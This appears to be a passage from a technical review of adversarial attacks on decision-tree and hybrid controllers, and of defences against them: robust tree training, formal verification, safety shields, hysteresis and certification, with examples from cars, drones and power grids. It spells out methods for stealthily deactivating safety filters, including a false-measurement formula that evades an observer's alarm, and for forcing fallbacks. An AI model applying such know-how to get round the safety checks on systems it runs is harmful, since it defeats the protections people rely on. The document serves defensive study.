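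Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attack a single tree by searching for a nearby leaf with a different label. The search starts at the leaf that the original input reaches, goes up to the parent node and looks in the other branch. If it finds no such leaf there, it goes up another level. The attack then changes the features tested along the way so that the input reaches the new leaf.

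They also tested whether images of handwritten digits altered to fool one type of model would fool another. The decision tree was the easiest to fool. It misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered images, depending on which model the attacker had crafted them against, while a neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. Some of the network's tests were easy, because the images crafted against the tree had changes about a tenth as large as the others. The tree misclassified 87.42% of the images crafted against logistic regression, a much simpler model. An attacker can therefore fool a tree without knowing its cutoffs or even knowing that it is a tree.

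Trees did better when the attacker had designed the attack against a different tree. Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each type on separate parts of the data. Images crafted to fool one neural network also fooled another at least 49% of the time, but images crafted to fool one tree were less likely to fool another. This helps a tree whose learned cutoffs are secret, but not a short rule that the attacker already knows.

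#### Finding the smallest change in an ensemble

To fool an ensemble, an attacker has to find one input that reaches the wrong leaf in enough trees to make the combined output wrong. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, express this as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The variables record whether each test is true or false and which leaf is active in each tree. The constraints make the tests agree with each other (an input under 5 is also under 10), match each active leaf to the tests that lead to it, and require the combined output to be wrong. The software then finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies these constraints. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the software proves no solution exists, no adversarial input exists either. The problem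 is NP-hard, so the software can take an extremely long time on large ensembles.

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven types of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and attacked 100 images that all of them had classified correctly. The two tree ensembles, with 1,000 and 80 trees, misclassified only 0.25% and 0.20% of the test images, about as few as the neural network. Yet they were the easiest to fool on all four measures of change, which included the number of altered pixels and the largest change to any pixel.

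The exact method did not work on the neural network, so Kantchelian and colleagues used ordinary searches, which may have missed the smallest change that would fool it and made it seem harder to fool than it was. Another of their models, equivalent to a shallow neural network, reduces this concern. The exact method did work on that model, which was about as hard to fool as the neural network.

They then tried to strengthen the larger ensemble by adding altered images in each of 1,000 training rounds, more than 11 million images in all. An attacker then had to alter more pixels to fool it than to fool any other model, but the ensemble became easier to fool on the three other measures. The added images simulated an attacker who changes a few pixels by any amount, and training on them did not protect against one who changes many pixels slightly.

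### Training trees to resist attacks

A tree-building program can instead account for the attacker whenever it chooses a cutoff. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, warn that trees may look more robust than they are because they lack gradients. An ordinary program picks the split that best separates the training examples. Their program assumes that an attacker can push any example within $\epsilon$ of the cutoff to the other side, and picks the split that would best separate the examples after the most harmful pushes. It approximates this worst case because computing it exactly would take too long.

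Their illustration has ten points. The best ordinary split classifies eight correctly, but the points lie so close to the cutoff that an attacker could cause all ten to be misclassified. Another split classifies only seven correctly, but it still does so after any permitted change to the points.

The table shows their results for single trees on three small datasets, with inputs that run from 0 to 1. They used the exact attack of Kantchelian and colleagues to measure the average smallest change needed to fool each tree.

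| Dataset | Change to fool ordinary tree | Change to fool robust tree | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.173 | 0.463 | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.060 | 0.203 | 74.7% | 68.8% |
| Ionosphere | 0.096 | 0.358 | 92.9% | 98.6% |

The attacker needed changes about three to four times as large. The effect on accuracy is less certain because the test sets were small and each difference comes from fewer than ten cases. On the ordinary diabetes tree, the leaf search of Papernot and colleagues changed inputs by 0.206 on average, more than three times the true minimum, so testing with that search alone would have greatly overestimated the tree's robustness.

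Ensembles benefited unevenly. A 200-tree ensemble for handwritten digits kept its 98.0% accuracy, while the change a general-purpose attack needed rose from 0.072 to 0.373. On a dataset of RNA sequences, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%, and the smallest change rose only from 0.034 to 0.054.

Later methods refine the choice of splits or search over whole trees. *Coevolutionary Algorithm for Building Robust Decision Trees under Minimax Regret* (Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk, 2023) describes several, including GROOT, which uses a faster measure of the attacker's effect on a split, and an exact method that is practical only for small datasets. The paper's own algorithm evolves a population of trees alongside a population of attacks. It beat four leading methods on 13 of 20 datasets in accuracy under the worst permitted attack.

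Żychowski and colleagues also argue that this measure can give useless trees high scores. In their example, a bank decides on three loan applications, and an attacker can make all three look identical. A tree can then get at most two right, which it can do by accepting everybody. They prefer to compare a tree with the best possible tree for the same altered data, and on that measure their program did best on all 20 datasets. Similarly, a controller that always brakes a car is perfectly robust, because no false reading changes its action, but it can't drive the car anywhere.

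Buijs (2020), in *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting*, made trees more robust without using attacks in training. He built them with more distance between the leaves for malicious cases and the region the tree treats as harmless. Compared with a leading attack-based method, his best approach for single trees was on average 3.17% more accurate and 5.5% less robust. An engineer writing rules by hand can apply the same idea by placing cutoffs away from common situations or by adding a safety margin.

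### What a computer can prove about a tree

The argument for trees is that a computer can find their worst case exactly. For a single tree, the box method takes time proportional to the number of nodes. The tree mentioned earlier from *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* has about 1,800 leaves and 50 inputs, so checking it takes at most about 90,000 comparisons per observation. A computer can therefore easily check a tree that is far too large for a person to read.

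Ensembles lose much of this advantage, although approximate methods help. Chen and colleagues' verification method proved that a robustly trained 200-tree ensemble would classify 78% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.2 per pixel. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the exact method. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) instead trains a restricted type of ensemble that is quick to verify.

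#### VIPER and Atari Pong

Bastani and colleagues' VIPER algorithm copies a network into a decision tree small enough to verify. For Atari Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of ten games each. The network played the first round and the latest tree played the rest, because a tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would seldom reach. The best tree had 769 nodes and a perfect score. Without VIPER's extra weight on states where a wrong move is especially harmful, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score.

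Bastani and colleagues then computed how far the readings could change at each of five random states before the tree chose a different action. The limits ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, in the units of the game's readings, and each computation took under 2.9 seconds. They also ran the verification program Reluplex on a neural network at the same five states. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. They did not report which policy withstood larger changes, so the experiment shows that the tree was easier to verify but not whether it was harder to fool.

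#### The counterexample in Pong

Proofs can also cover whole games. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent, and extracted a 31-node tree that averaged a perfect 250 over 50 test games. They then used a logic solver, Z3, to check whether a ball starting in the upper half of the screen could ever get past the paddle. They found that it could. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss.

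The tree was readable enough for a person to repair it by adding one test at the top that chose a safer action in that region. Lengthening the paddle slightly also fixed the fault. After each change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller would never lose. Perfect test scores had not revealed the fault, and neither fix required retraining.

For cart-pole, a tree with one test and two leaves kept the pole up in every trial. Bastani and colleagues used Z3 to prove in 1.5 seconds that the tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten time steps and with a simplified model of the motion. Stability is a stricter property that requires the system to settle at its goal. The network and the tree extracted from it both scored perfectly, but neither was stable. The researchers obtained a stable tree by copying a conventional feedback controller instead, and proved that the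 system would settle from any state with all four measurements within 0.03 of the goal.

The Pong radii show that a small false reading will not change the action at five particular states, while the simplified Pong and cart-pole proofs show that the controller behaves well when its readings are correct. A bound on worst-case return would have to cover false readings at every step of a run and their cumulative effects.

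### Faults that a tree copies and faults that it adds

A decision tree distilled from a neural network can inherit the network's faults. In the main example of *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020), a taxi collects passengers on a grid. Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues used the solver Z3 to search for runs in which the tree fails, such as by driving in an endless loop without collecting anybody, and replayed each run with the network in control. Z3 found thousands of these runs within minutes, and the network failed in many of them too. Z3 could not solve even very small problems when applied directly to the network.

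An attacker could use the same shortcut to look for weaknesses in a network through its tree. It is less reliable for a defender, because the network can have faults even when a search finds none in the tree. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that trained networks and the trees extracted from them both show many violations of correctness.

The tree can also be used to build a controller with guarantees. A program searches for a controller that always obeys a rule, such as visiting a petrol station at regular intervals, and rewards it for agreeing with the tree. The resulting controller provably obeys the rule and keeps much of the network's performance. A second example has a bus that must travel between two stations without hitting a taxi. No controller can guarantee this if the taxi tries to block the road, so the program assumes that the taxi follows a decision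 tree (a "magic book"). The guarantee would not hold against an adversarial policy, because the taxi would no longer follow that tree.

Copying a network into a tree can also add faults. Bastani and colleagues report that the mistake in their simplified Pong tree did not occur in the original network, though the network may have had others. *Fidelity*, a common measure of how well a tree copies a network, is the share of recorded states in which both choose the same action. It can hide such faults, because a tree with 99% fidelity could still differ from its network in the rare states that an attacker would look for.

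A decision tree trained to imitate a neural network tends to perform better when the network is more robust. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard trained two DQN agents on each of three simple control tasks, with the same target score but different amounts of training. They measured how much random noise in the observations hurt each agent's performance, then trained a tree to imitate each one. The trees that imitated the more noise-resistant agents usually performed better. The experiment did not test whether a deliberate attack on the network would also work on the tree.

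Designers can train a tree directly instead of copying a network. Vos and Verwer (2024) did this in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, using an algorithm that adjusts the whole tree to raise its return, and found it competitive with methods that imitate a network. A tree trained this way inherits no faults from a network, but training can still introduce others.

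None of these studies compared how much reward a tree policy and a network policy lost under the same attack in the same task. The closest comparisons used classifiers, and in those the trees did worse. Huang and colleagues showed that attacks transfer between policies trained for the same game, but all their policies were neural networks. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence that a tree controller is either harder or easier to fool than a network.

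### Networks that can also be verified

Supporters of trees sometimes argue that only a tree can come with guarantees. Recent work on small networks contradicts this. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a network on whole sets of possible readings instead of single ones. They write each set as a centre $c$ plus a matrix $G$ of directions in which the readings may vary:

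$$\{c + G\beta : \text{every entry of } \beta \text{ is between } -1 \text{ and } 1\}.$$

A layer that multiplies its input by $A$ and adds $b$ turns this into a set with centre $Ac + b$ and directions $AG$. Suppose a one-layer network for the car sets its acceleration to 0.1 times the gap minus 0.5 times the closing speed. At 30 m and 4 m/s, the acceleration is 1 m/s². If the gap reading may be wrong by 2 m and the speed by 1 m/s, the acceleration can change by at most $0.1 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.7$ m/s², so it stays between 0.3 and 1.7 m/s² under any attack within these limits. For non-linear layers, the method computes a slightly larger set that is certain to contain every possible output. Training penalizes the size of the final set, which makes the network less sensitive and the bounds tighter.

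Wendl and colleagues verify the network together with a model of the system it controls. At each step $t$, their software computes a set $\mathcal{S}_t$ containing every state that the system could have reached under any permitted false readings. In their tasks, the penalty at each step is the weighted distance from a goal $s^*$, so the return from $s_0$ cannot be lower than

$$\underline{V}(s_0) = -\sum_t \gamma^t \max_{s\in \mathcal{S}_t} w^\top |s - s^*|,$$

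where $w$ holds the weights. This is a guaranteed lower bound on worst-case return, which the robustness checks for the Pong tree did not provide.

On tasks such as flying a simulated quadrotor and balancing a pendulum, Wendl and colleagues could verify their networks against false readings up to nine times as large as they could for networks trained in other ways. Networks trained against particular attacks withstood those attacks better, but their guaranteed performance was no better than that of ordinary networks. The table shows how long four verification programs took on a navigation task.

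| Program | Ordinary network | Set-based network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423.45 s | 1.99 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130.12 s | 20.65 s |
| JuliaReach | Could not verify | 4.49 s |
| NNV | Could not verify | 1,903.24 s |

These networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The verification programs cannot yet handle more complex simulations such as Hopper, so Wendl and colleagues could only test their networks there with attacks. The most robust networks were also more cautious, and one quadrotor took longer to reach its goal.

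Trees can be verified faster and more exactly than neural networks, but proofs about a whole run require a model of the system for either kind of controller. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their tree would never lose at Atari Pong, because they had no model of the game. A computer can check the example car's two braking tests almost instantly. To prove that the car never crashes, its designer would also need to model the brakes and the traffic and verify the network, which drives whenever neither test calls for braking.

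## What the rules guarantee when the observation is false

A rule can act only on what the controller observes. If the example car's radar reports 10.1 m when the true gap is 9.5 m, the 10 m rule does not trigger. A guarantee about readings holds for the true state only if the two are close enough, and the designer has to decide in advance how close that is.

### Observed and true states

Write $A(s)$ for the actions that the rules permit in state $s$, and suppose the designer has shown that all of them are safe there. A running controller receives a reading $o$ and chooses from $A(o)$. The guarantee covers the true state $s$ only if

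$$A(o) \subseteq A(s),$$

which means that the rules would also permit, in the true state, everything they permit for the reading. In the example, $A(o)$ contains all of the car's actions and $A(s)$ contains only "brake", so the guarantee fails.

*Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) calls this failure *deactivation* and studies it in safety filters, which replace an unsafe command with the closest safe one. A false estimate of the state deactivates the filter if the filter would accept some action for the estimate that it would reject for the true state. Deactivation alone causes no accident because, as with any shield, the network must also propose a harmful action. In the example car, the network and the rules share the same two measurements, so one false reading may both deactivate the rules and lead the network to propose a harmful action.

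### A safety margin for the car

The repair is to allow only actions that are safe in every true state that could have produced the reading. If a reading can be wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the consistent states are $C(o) = \{s : |s - o| \le \epsilon\}$, and the repaired rule permits

$$A_{\text{rob}}(o) = \bigcap_{s \in C(o)} A(s).$$

The true state is always in $C(o)$, so any action in $A_{\text{rob}}(o)$ is safe in the true state, even if the attacker knows the rule and the margin.

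Suppose the car's gap reading may be wrong by up to 0.6 m. The true gap could then be under 10 m whenever the reading $o$ satisfies $o - 0.6 < 10$, so the car has to brake at any reading under 10.6 m. The table shows what the gap test alone does at each true gap.

| True gap | Cutoff at 10 m | Cutoff at 10.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9.4 m | Brakes | Brakes |
| 9.4 to 10 m | An attacker can prevent necessary braking | Brakes |
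| 10 to 10.6 m | An attacker can cause needless braking | Brakes needlessly when readings are accurate |
| 10.6 to 11.2 m | Does not brake | An attacker can cause needless braking |
| Over 11.2 m | Does not brake | Does not brake |

An attacker can still change the outcome within a 1.2 m band, but the margin moves that whole band to gaps where braking is unnecessary. The attacker can therefore make the car brake needlessly but cannot stop it braking when the rule requires it.

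The time-to-collision test needs its own margin. If the speed reading may also be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the car has to brake when $(\text{gap} - 0.6)/(\text{speed} + 0.5)$ is under 2 s, which means when the gap is under twice the speed plus 1.6 m. At 14.4 m/s, it starts braking at 30.4 m instead of 28.8 m.

An engineer can do this calculation by hand, which is an advantage of short rules over networks. But the result holds only if the error stays within $\epsilon$. A reading that is one second old can be wrong by 10 m, as in the earlier example. To cover that error, the controller would have to brake at every gap under 20 m when the readings are accurate, and at gaps of up to 30 m under attack.

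### Hiding the danger from a safety filter

Many controllers use an *observer*, which estimates the state by combining each measurement with a model of the motion. An alarm sounds if a measurement differs from the observer's prediction by more than $\delta$, so an attacker cannot suddenly add 10 m to the gap without being detected. Arnström and Teixeira's attack avoids the alarm by adding a small error to every measurement, always in the same direction.

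Their example is an object approaching a boundary, with an acceleration between −1 and 1. Its position $x_1$ is negative on the safe side and its velocity is $x_2$. The filter uses the safety margin

$$h(x) = -2x_1 - x_2^2,$$

which is positive when the distance to the boundary is greater than the stopping distance, $x_2^2/2$. The attacker wants the estimate $\hat{x}$ to have a larger margin than the true state. If $\hat{y}$ is the measurement that the observer expects and $K$ determines how strongly each measurement corrects the estimate, the best false measurement that avoids the alarm is

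$$y^a = \hat{y} + \delta\, \mathrm{sign}\big(K^\top \nabla h(\hat{x})\big)$$

when the alarm limits the error in each measurement separately. This is the same construction as FGSM, except that the gradient comes from the fixed safety rule and not from a neural network. A rule can therefore be unlearned and still show an attacker which way to push.

The attacker in this first version has to know $K$, the alarm threshold and the current estimate. Arnström and Teixeira (2024), in *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, removed most of these requirements. Their second attacker sees only the observer's inputs and outputs, fits a model to those data and uses it to approximate the safe region. In an example with an inverted pendulum, this attack made the system leave the safe set while the filter was running, even though the rule was kept secret.

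The constant direction of the false observations can also help the defender detect the attack. Ordinary noise should push the estimate towards safety about as often as towards danger, so Arnström and Teixeira propose a second alarm that averages the direction of the errors over time and goes off if they keep pointing to the inside of the safe region.

### Comparing several sensors

A limit on the size of the error is not the only way to define the consistent states. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, let the attacker change a sensor's readings by any amount, but assume that the attacker controls at most $q$ of the $p$ sensors. Their filter tries every group $\Gamma$ of $p - q$ sensors and looks for states that explain the recent readings of the whole group:

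$$C = \bigcup_{\Gamma} \{s : s \text{ is consistent with every sensor in } \Gamma\}.$$

At least one group contains only uncompromised sensors, so $C$ contains the true state. The filter then picks the command closest to the controller's own among those that are safe in every state in $C$. For a car with a radar and a camera, either of which might give a false reading, this amounts to the earlier rule of braking if either reading is under 10 m.

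Tan and colleagues tested this on a drone that flew between four points just inside a square boundary. They attacked one of two copies of its position reading in four ways: fixing it at a constant value, adding noise, scaling it down and shifting it. In simulation, the constant-value and scaling attacks made the drone cross the boundary even with an ordinary safety filter active. In a test on a real drone, a larger shift also pushed it out. The new filter brought the drone back inside each time, but the drone took a more cautious path under the shifting attack.

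These are encouraging results for a fixed rule, but the attacks were simple and nobody adapted them to the filter. On the real drone, the second position signal was a software copy of the first, so the test did not include the small disagreements that naturally occur between independent sensors. The guarantee also requires that there always be a command that is safe for every plausible state. When there was none, the drone switched to a zero-velocity command. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that under some attacks no command can rule out danger.

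### When no action is safe enough

The more states a reading could come from, the fewer actions are safe in all of them. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, where a simulated robot stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's position from camera images. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to replace each single estimate with a set of estimates that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set, as in the formula for $A_{\text{rob}}$.

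Raising the chosen probability made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway, but it made the sets larger, and the robot more often got *stuck*, meaning that the shield permitted no action. The 95% figure also assumes that new images resemble those used to calibrate the method, and an attacker who alters the images breaks that assumption.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, soften the requirement. Their shield tracks *beliefs*, which assign a probability to each possible state. It does not know the exact error rates of the perception network, only a range for each, so it keeps a whole set $\mathcal{B}$ of beliefs that fit the history. It permits an action $a$ if

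$$\min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{s:\, a \in A(s)} b(s) \ge \beta,$$

that is, if the action is safe with probability at least $\beta$ even under the most pessimistic belief. Their worked example, translated to the car, starts with a 40% to 60% probability that the gap is long. The sensor then reports "long", which it does 70% to 90% of the time when the gap is long and 20% to 40% of the time when it is short. The most pessimistic new belief is

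$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54,$$

so a shield with $\beta = 0.6$ still forbids accelerating, although the most optimistic belief is 0.87.

Scarbro and Mangal put this strict shield around DQN controllers and compared it with a shield that tracks a single belief based on average error rates. To simulate an adversary, they searched the permitted ranges for the error rates that made each shielded controller fail most often. Each entry in the table covers 200 runs, with the shield at the setting that had the fewest failures.

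| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Strict | 27.0% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Taxiing | Single belief | 37.5% | 14.0% | 48.5% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Strict | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Single belief | 12% | 56% | 32% |

The strict shield had fewer failures on both tasks but finished fewer runs. On the taxiing task with a different set of perception data, the conformal shield at its safest setting failed in 15.5% of runs and got stuck in 84%. Accepting more stuck runs to reduce failures makes more sense for a taxiing aircraft, which can stop and call its pilot, than for an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop.

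The formal guarantee also weakens as the number of steps grows. In these tasks, a permitted action that is actually safe always keeps the system in its safe region, so the guaranteed probability of staying there for $H$ steps is $\beta^H$. With $\beta = 0.95$ and the 20 steps of the taxiing task, that is only about 36%. The guarantee covers only error rates within the ranges estimated from data, and an attacker who tampers with images could cause errors far more often than those ranges allow.

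### Forcing the safe rule to act

An attacker can also exploit the rules' caution by faking danger rather than hiding it, so that the safe rule keeps taking over and the system stops doing its job. An attacker limited to errors of 0.6 m can do this to the car only at gaps of up to 11.2 m, but one with no limit can stop it on an empty road.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) analyses this trade-off for learned controllers in mobile-phone networks. Its monitor switches to a fallback when the readings are consistent with any state too close to the boundary. An attacker who can move the system in a direction that the readings do not reveal can trigger the fallback at will, and no monitor that relies on those readings can prevent this. The paper concludes that the design "converts a safety failure into an availability cost".

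A better monitor can still delay the switch to the fallback. In the paper's example, the monitor that tracked all states consistent with its observations kept the system safe and switched at step 13, while a fail-closed monitor, which treats doubt as danger, switched at step 5. When the first monitor instead used the state from the start of its observation window without projecting it forward to the present, the system left the safe region at step 16.

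The fallback action can itself be dangerous. Braking is harmless on an empty road, but it can cause a crash on a motorway with a lorry close behind. An attacker who wants a crash may then do better with a false reading of 9 m than by hiding an obstacle, because the rule will reliably brake in response. A designer can make this attack less attractive by choosing a milder response, such as easing off the accelerator, when only one sensor reports danger, but the car will then also stop later when the danger is real.

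An attacker does not always need to falsify readings. *Not an Accident* (2026) shows how an attacker can insert goals that steer a humanoid robot into a position where no safe command is left for its safety filter to choose. According to the paper, this happens because such filters use only the current state and do not check whether a safe action will still exist later. The example car's 2-second rule has the same weakness at high speeds. A shield computed from a correct model avoids this weakness, but the paper describes a general solution for humanoid robots as an open research problem.

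### Hysteresis and MultiHyRL

An attacker can also exploit a cutoff without making the tree or the network choose badly for long. Suppose the true gap is steady at 10.1 m, the original cutoff is 10 m, and the attacker alternately subtracts and adds 0.6 m. The readings jump between 9.5 m and 10.7 m, so control switches between the tree and the network at every step, which engineers call *chattering*.

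The standard fix is *hysteresis*, which makes the switch depend on which part is already in control. A thermostat does this by turning the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. The car could start braking when the reading falls below 10 m and stop only when it rises above 11.5 m. An attacker who can shift the reading by 0.6 m could then start the braking only at true gaps under 10.6 m and end it only at true gaps over 10.9 m. No steady gap satisfies both conditions, so the attacker cannot cause chattering.

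de Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *MultiHyRL*, built a vehicle controller on this principle. A vehicle heading straight for an obstacle can pass it on either side, and an ordinary policy has a line in front of the obstacle where its choice flips. Near that line, small errors in the measured position can make the vehicle steer left, then right, then left again, until it gets stuck in front of the obstacle or hits it.

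MultiHyRL trains an ordinary PPO policy and simulates pairs of nearby starting points to find where their paths separate. It then divides the space into two overlapping regions, $M_0$ and $M_1$, and trains a new policy for each, with a penalty for leaving its region. One policy always passes the obstacle clockwise and the other anticlockwise. A stored value $k$, either 0 or 1, records which policy is active. If $o$ is the measured position, the switching rule for a single obstacle is

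$$k_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } o \in M_k \\ 1-k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The line where the original policy switched decisions lies inside the overlap, so small errors there no longer change the active policy. A second stored value records which obstacle the vehicle is avoiding, so the method also works with several obstacles.

De Priester and colleagues compared the controllers in two simulated environments, one with eight obstacles and one with ten, using an error signal that changed sign at every sampling step. They tested each controller without errors, with position errors, with orientation errors and with both. The ordinary PPO controller got stuck from a few starting points even without errors and from many more with them. The MultiHyRL controller reached its target from every starting point in all four conditions, though usually by a slightly longer route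 when there were no errors.

This result supports fixed rules more directly than most, because a fixed switching rule prevented a failure caused by false observations. The test does not fully separate the rule's effect from that of MultiHyRL's two newly trained policies, and the boundaries of its regions were learned. Like the water tank's shield, the switching rule has a memory, which a plain decision tree lacks. The protection is specific to chattering. The error signal followed a set pattern, so the test does not show what an attacker could do by choosing each error to cause the most harm.

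If the network is driving the example car and the sensor reads 10.1 m at a true gap of 9.5 m, hysteresis alone would not start the braking. The designer would also have to add the margin, so that braking starts at 10.6 m and ends at 12.1 m. Hysteresis can even prolong a forced fallback. With the original cutoff and a true gap of 10.5 m, a single false reading of 9.9 m starts the braking, and accurate readings do not end it until the gap reaches 11.5 m.

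### Learned switching

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) has the most thorough test of a backup policy under attack. The attack takes a state from a safe run, moves the system slightly and lets the controller continue from there. It succeeds if the system later becomes unsafe, for example if a robot falls over.

Random displacements rarely worked, so Xiong, Zhu and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Each run was scored by its least safe moment, and the search looked for displacements that brought this score below zero. It made 40 attempts from each state, the first ten random. For a simulated humanoid, the search changed only the nine inputs that mattered most, and about 2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.38% of random ones.

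The *detector* that triggers the backup learns to distinguish states that followed a successful attack from states in safe runs. Reinforcement learning then trains the backup, or *auxiliary policy*, with rewards for staying safe and for reaching states that the detector classifies as safe.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues tested the defence on 20 controllers. They first checked how many attacks on the original controller it stopped, then searched again for attacks on the defended controller. The table shows seven of the 20.

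| Controlled system | Attempts that succeeded originally | Attacks stopped | Reduction in unsafe states found by a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (A2C) | 1.26% | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Running robot (DDPG) | 11.84% | 88.2% | 67.3% |
| Humanoid robot (PPO) | 2.00% | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| One-legged robot (PPO) | 5.27% | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| F-16 aircraft (PPO) | 2.60% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Four-car platoon (DDPG) | 3.82% | 100% | 94.7% |
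| Pendulum (DDPG) | 8.72% | 100% | 100% |

Across all 20 controllers, the defence stopped between 82.6% and 100% of the attacks on the original controllers. It stopped all of them for four controllers, all on the simpler control tasks. The last column shows a harder test, in which the search could look for weaknesses in the defence itself. The humanoid's defence stopped 91.9% of the old attacks, but the new search found only 22.9% fewer unsafe states than before. The defence changed the average return by only 5.78%.

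These results are good evidence for switching to a second policy in dangerous states, but not for fixed rules, because both the detector and the auxiliary policy are learned. The attack also moves the system itself instead of falsifying the observation, so the detector receives a correct reading of the new state. For the example car, this would be like pushing it 0.6 m closer to the car ahead while its radar still works. A false reading could mislead the detector and both policies at once, which the study did not test. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues also say they offer no verifiable guarantee, partly because no policy can recover from some states.

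### Certifying safety in the true state

In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) offer the kind of guarantee the detector lacks. They define safety by the true state, and $\epsilon^*$ as the largest error such that no sequence of false observations within that limit can lead to an unsafe state in the next $T$ steps. Computing $\epsilon^*$ exactly is usually infeasible, so their algorithm, TASC, computes a guaranteed lower bound.

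Their controller has two networks. One estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from an image, and the other uses those positions to choose an action. TASC starts from a known state and a small $\epsilon$. It computes every set of positions that the attacker could make the first network output, then every action that the second network could choose as a result. It runs each action in a simulator and repeats the calculation from the resulting state. If all the resulting paths are safe, it tries a larger $\epsilon$.

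The number of possible paths grows quickly, but an attacker can usually cause only a few of them. In three simulated driving scenarios, TASC had to examine less than 5% of the possible paths even over a short horizon, and less than 0.01% over ten steps. Neither ordinary training nor basic training on attacked images produced a controller with a meaningful certificate. A method that trained the two networks together against attacks, and also trained the first to estimate positions correctly under attack, produced controllers with good certificates and high rewards in all three scenarios.

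Both parts of the certified controller are learned, so a guarantee about the true state does not require fixed rules. But fixed rules could make such a guarantee easier to compute. If the example car has three actions, 15 steps allow $3^{15}$ action sequences, or about 14 million. With the original 10 m cutoff and errors of up to 0.6 m, every possible reading is below the cutoff when the true gap is under 9.4 m, so the car brakes and the attacker cannot change that. If this happened at five of the 15 steps, at most $3^{10}$ sequences, or about 59,000, would remain to check. TASC would still need an accurate simulator, and its certificate would cover only the chosen starting state and the next 15 steps.

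## Evidence from power-grid controllers

Many of the software agents built for a series of power-grid competitions combine fixed rules with a learned policy, and researchers have attacked several of them. The rules handle calm periods, and the learned policy takes over when a power line comes close to its limit. This is the opposite of the example car, where the network handles ordinary driving and the rules take over in danger. An attacker who creates an emergency on the grid therefore puts the learned policy in control.

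### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The French grid operator RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, or L2RPN, in 2019. An agent runs a simulated transmission grid in steps of five minutes. It mainly watches the *loading* of each line, which is the current divided by the most the line can safely carry:

$$\rho = \frac{I}{I_{\max}}$$

A line that carries 450 amps and has a limit of 500 has a loading of 0.9. If a line's loading stays above 1 for too long, the line disconnects and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload. The run ends if any generator or consumer loses its connection.

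Agents can change how much the generators produce, but that is expensive, so they mostly rearrange the grid. They switch lines on and off or split a substation so that its lines form two separate groups. A grid with 36 substations and 59 lines allows nearly 70,000 such actions.

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes how fixed rules were added to these agents. One of the two competition winners in 2019 used reinforcement learning alone. The other added an *activation threshold*, so the agent does nothing while every line is below a set loading. Every later entry described in the paper has such a threshold. The winner of a 2020 competition added a rule that reconnects any disconnected line, and the next winner added one that returns the grid to its original layout once it is safe.

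The next competition, in the summer of 2020, had a robustness track with an opponent that cut power lines. Scores ranged from −100 for immediate failure to 100, with 0 for doing nothing and 80 for finishing every scenario.

### PowRL

*PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) describes a typical hybrid. A neural network trained with PPO chooses among 240 rearrangements of the grid, which the researchers selected through simulation. Fixed rules keep the neural network inactive while the grid is operating acceptably, reconnect lines as soon as the waiting time after an outage or maintenance ends, restore the original layout after an emergency, and forbid disconnections that would split the grid in two.

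PowRL's gate looks one step ahead. The agent simulates doing nothing and takes the highest loading that results, $\hat\rho_0$. With a threshold $\tau$, it then acts as follows:

$$a = \begin{cases} \text{do nothing, or restore the original layout} & \text{if } \hat\rho_0 \le \tau \\ \text{the network's action, plus any possible reconnection} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

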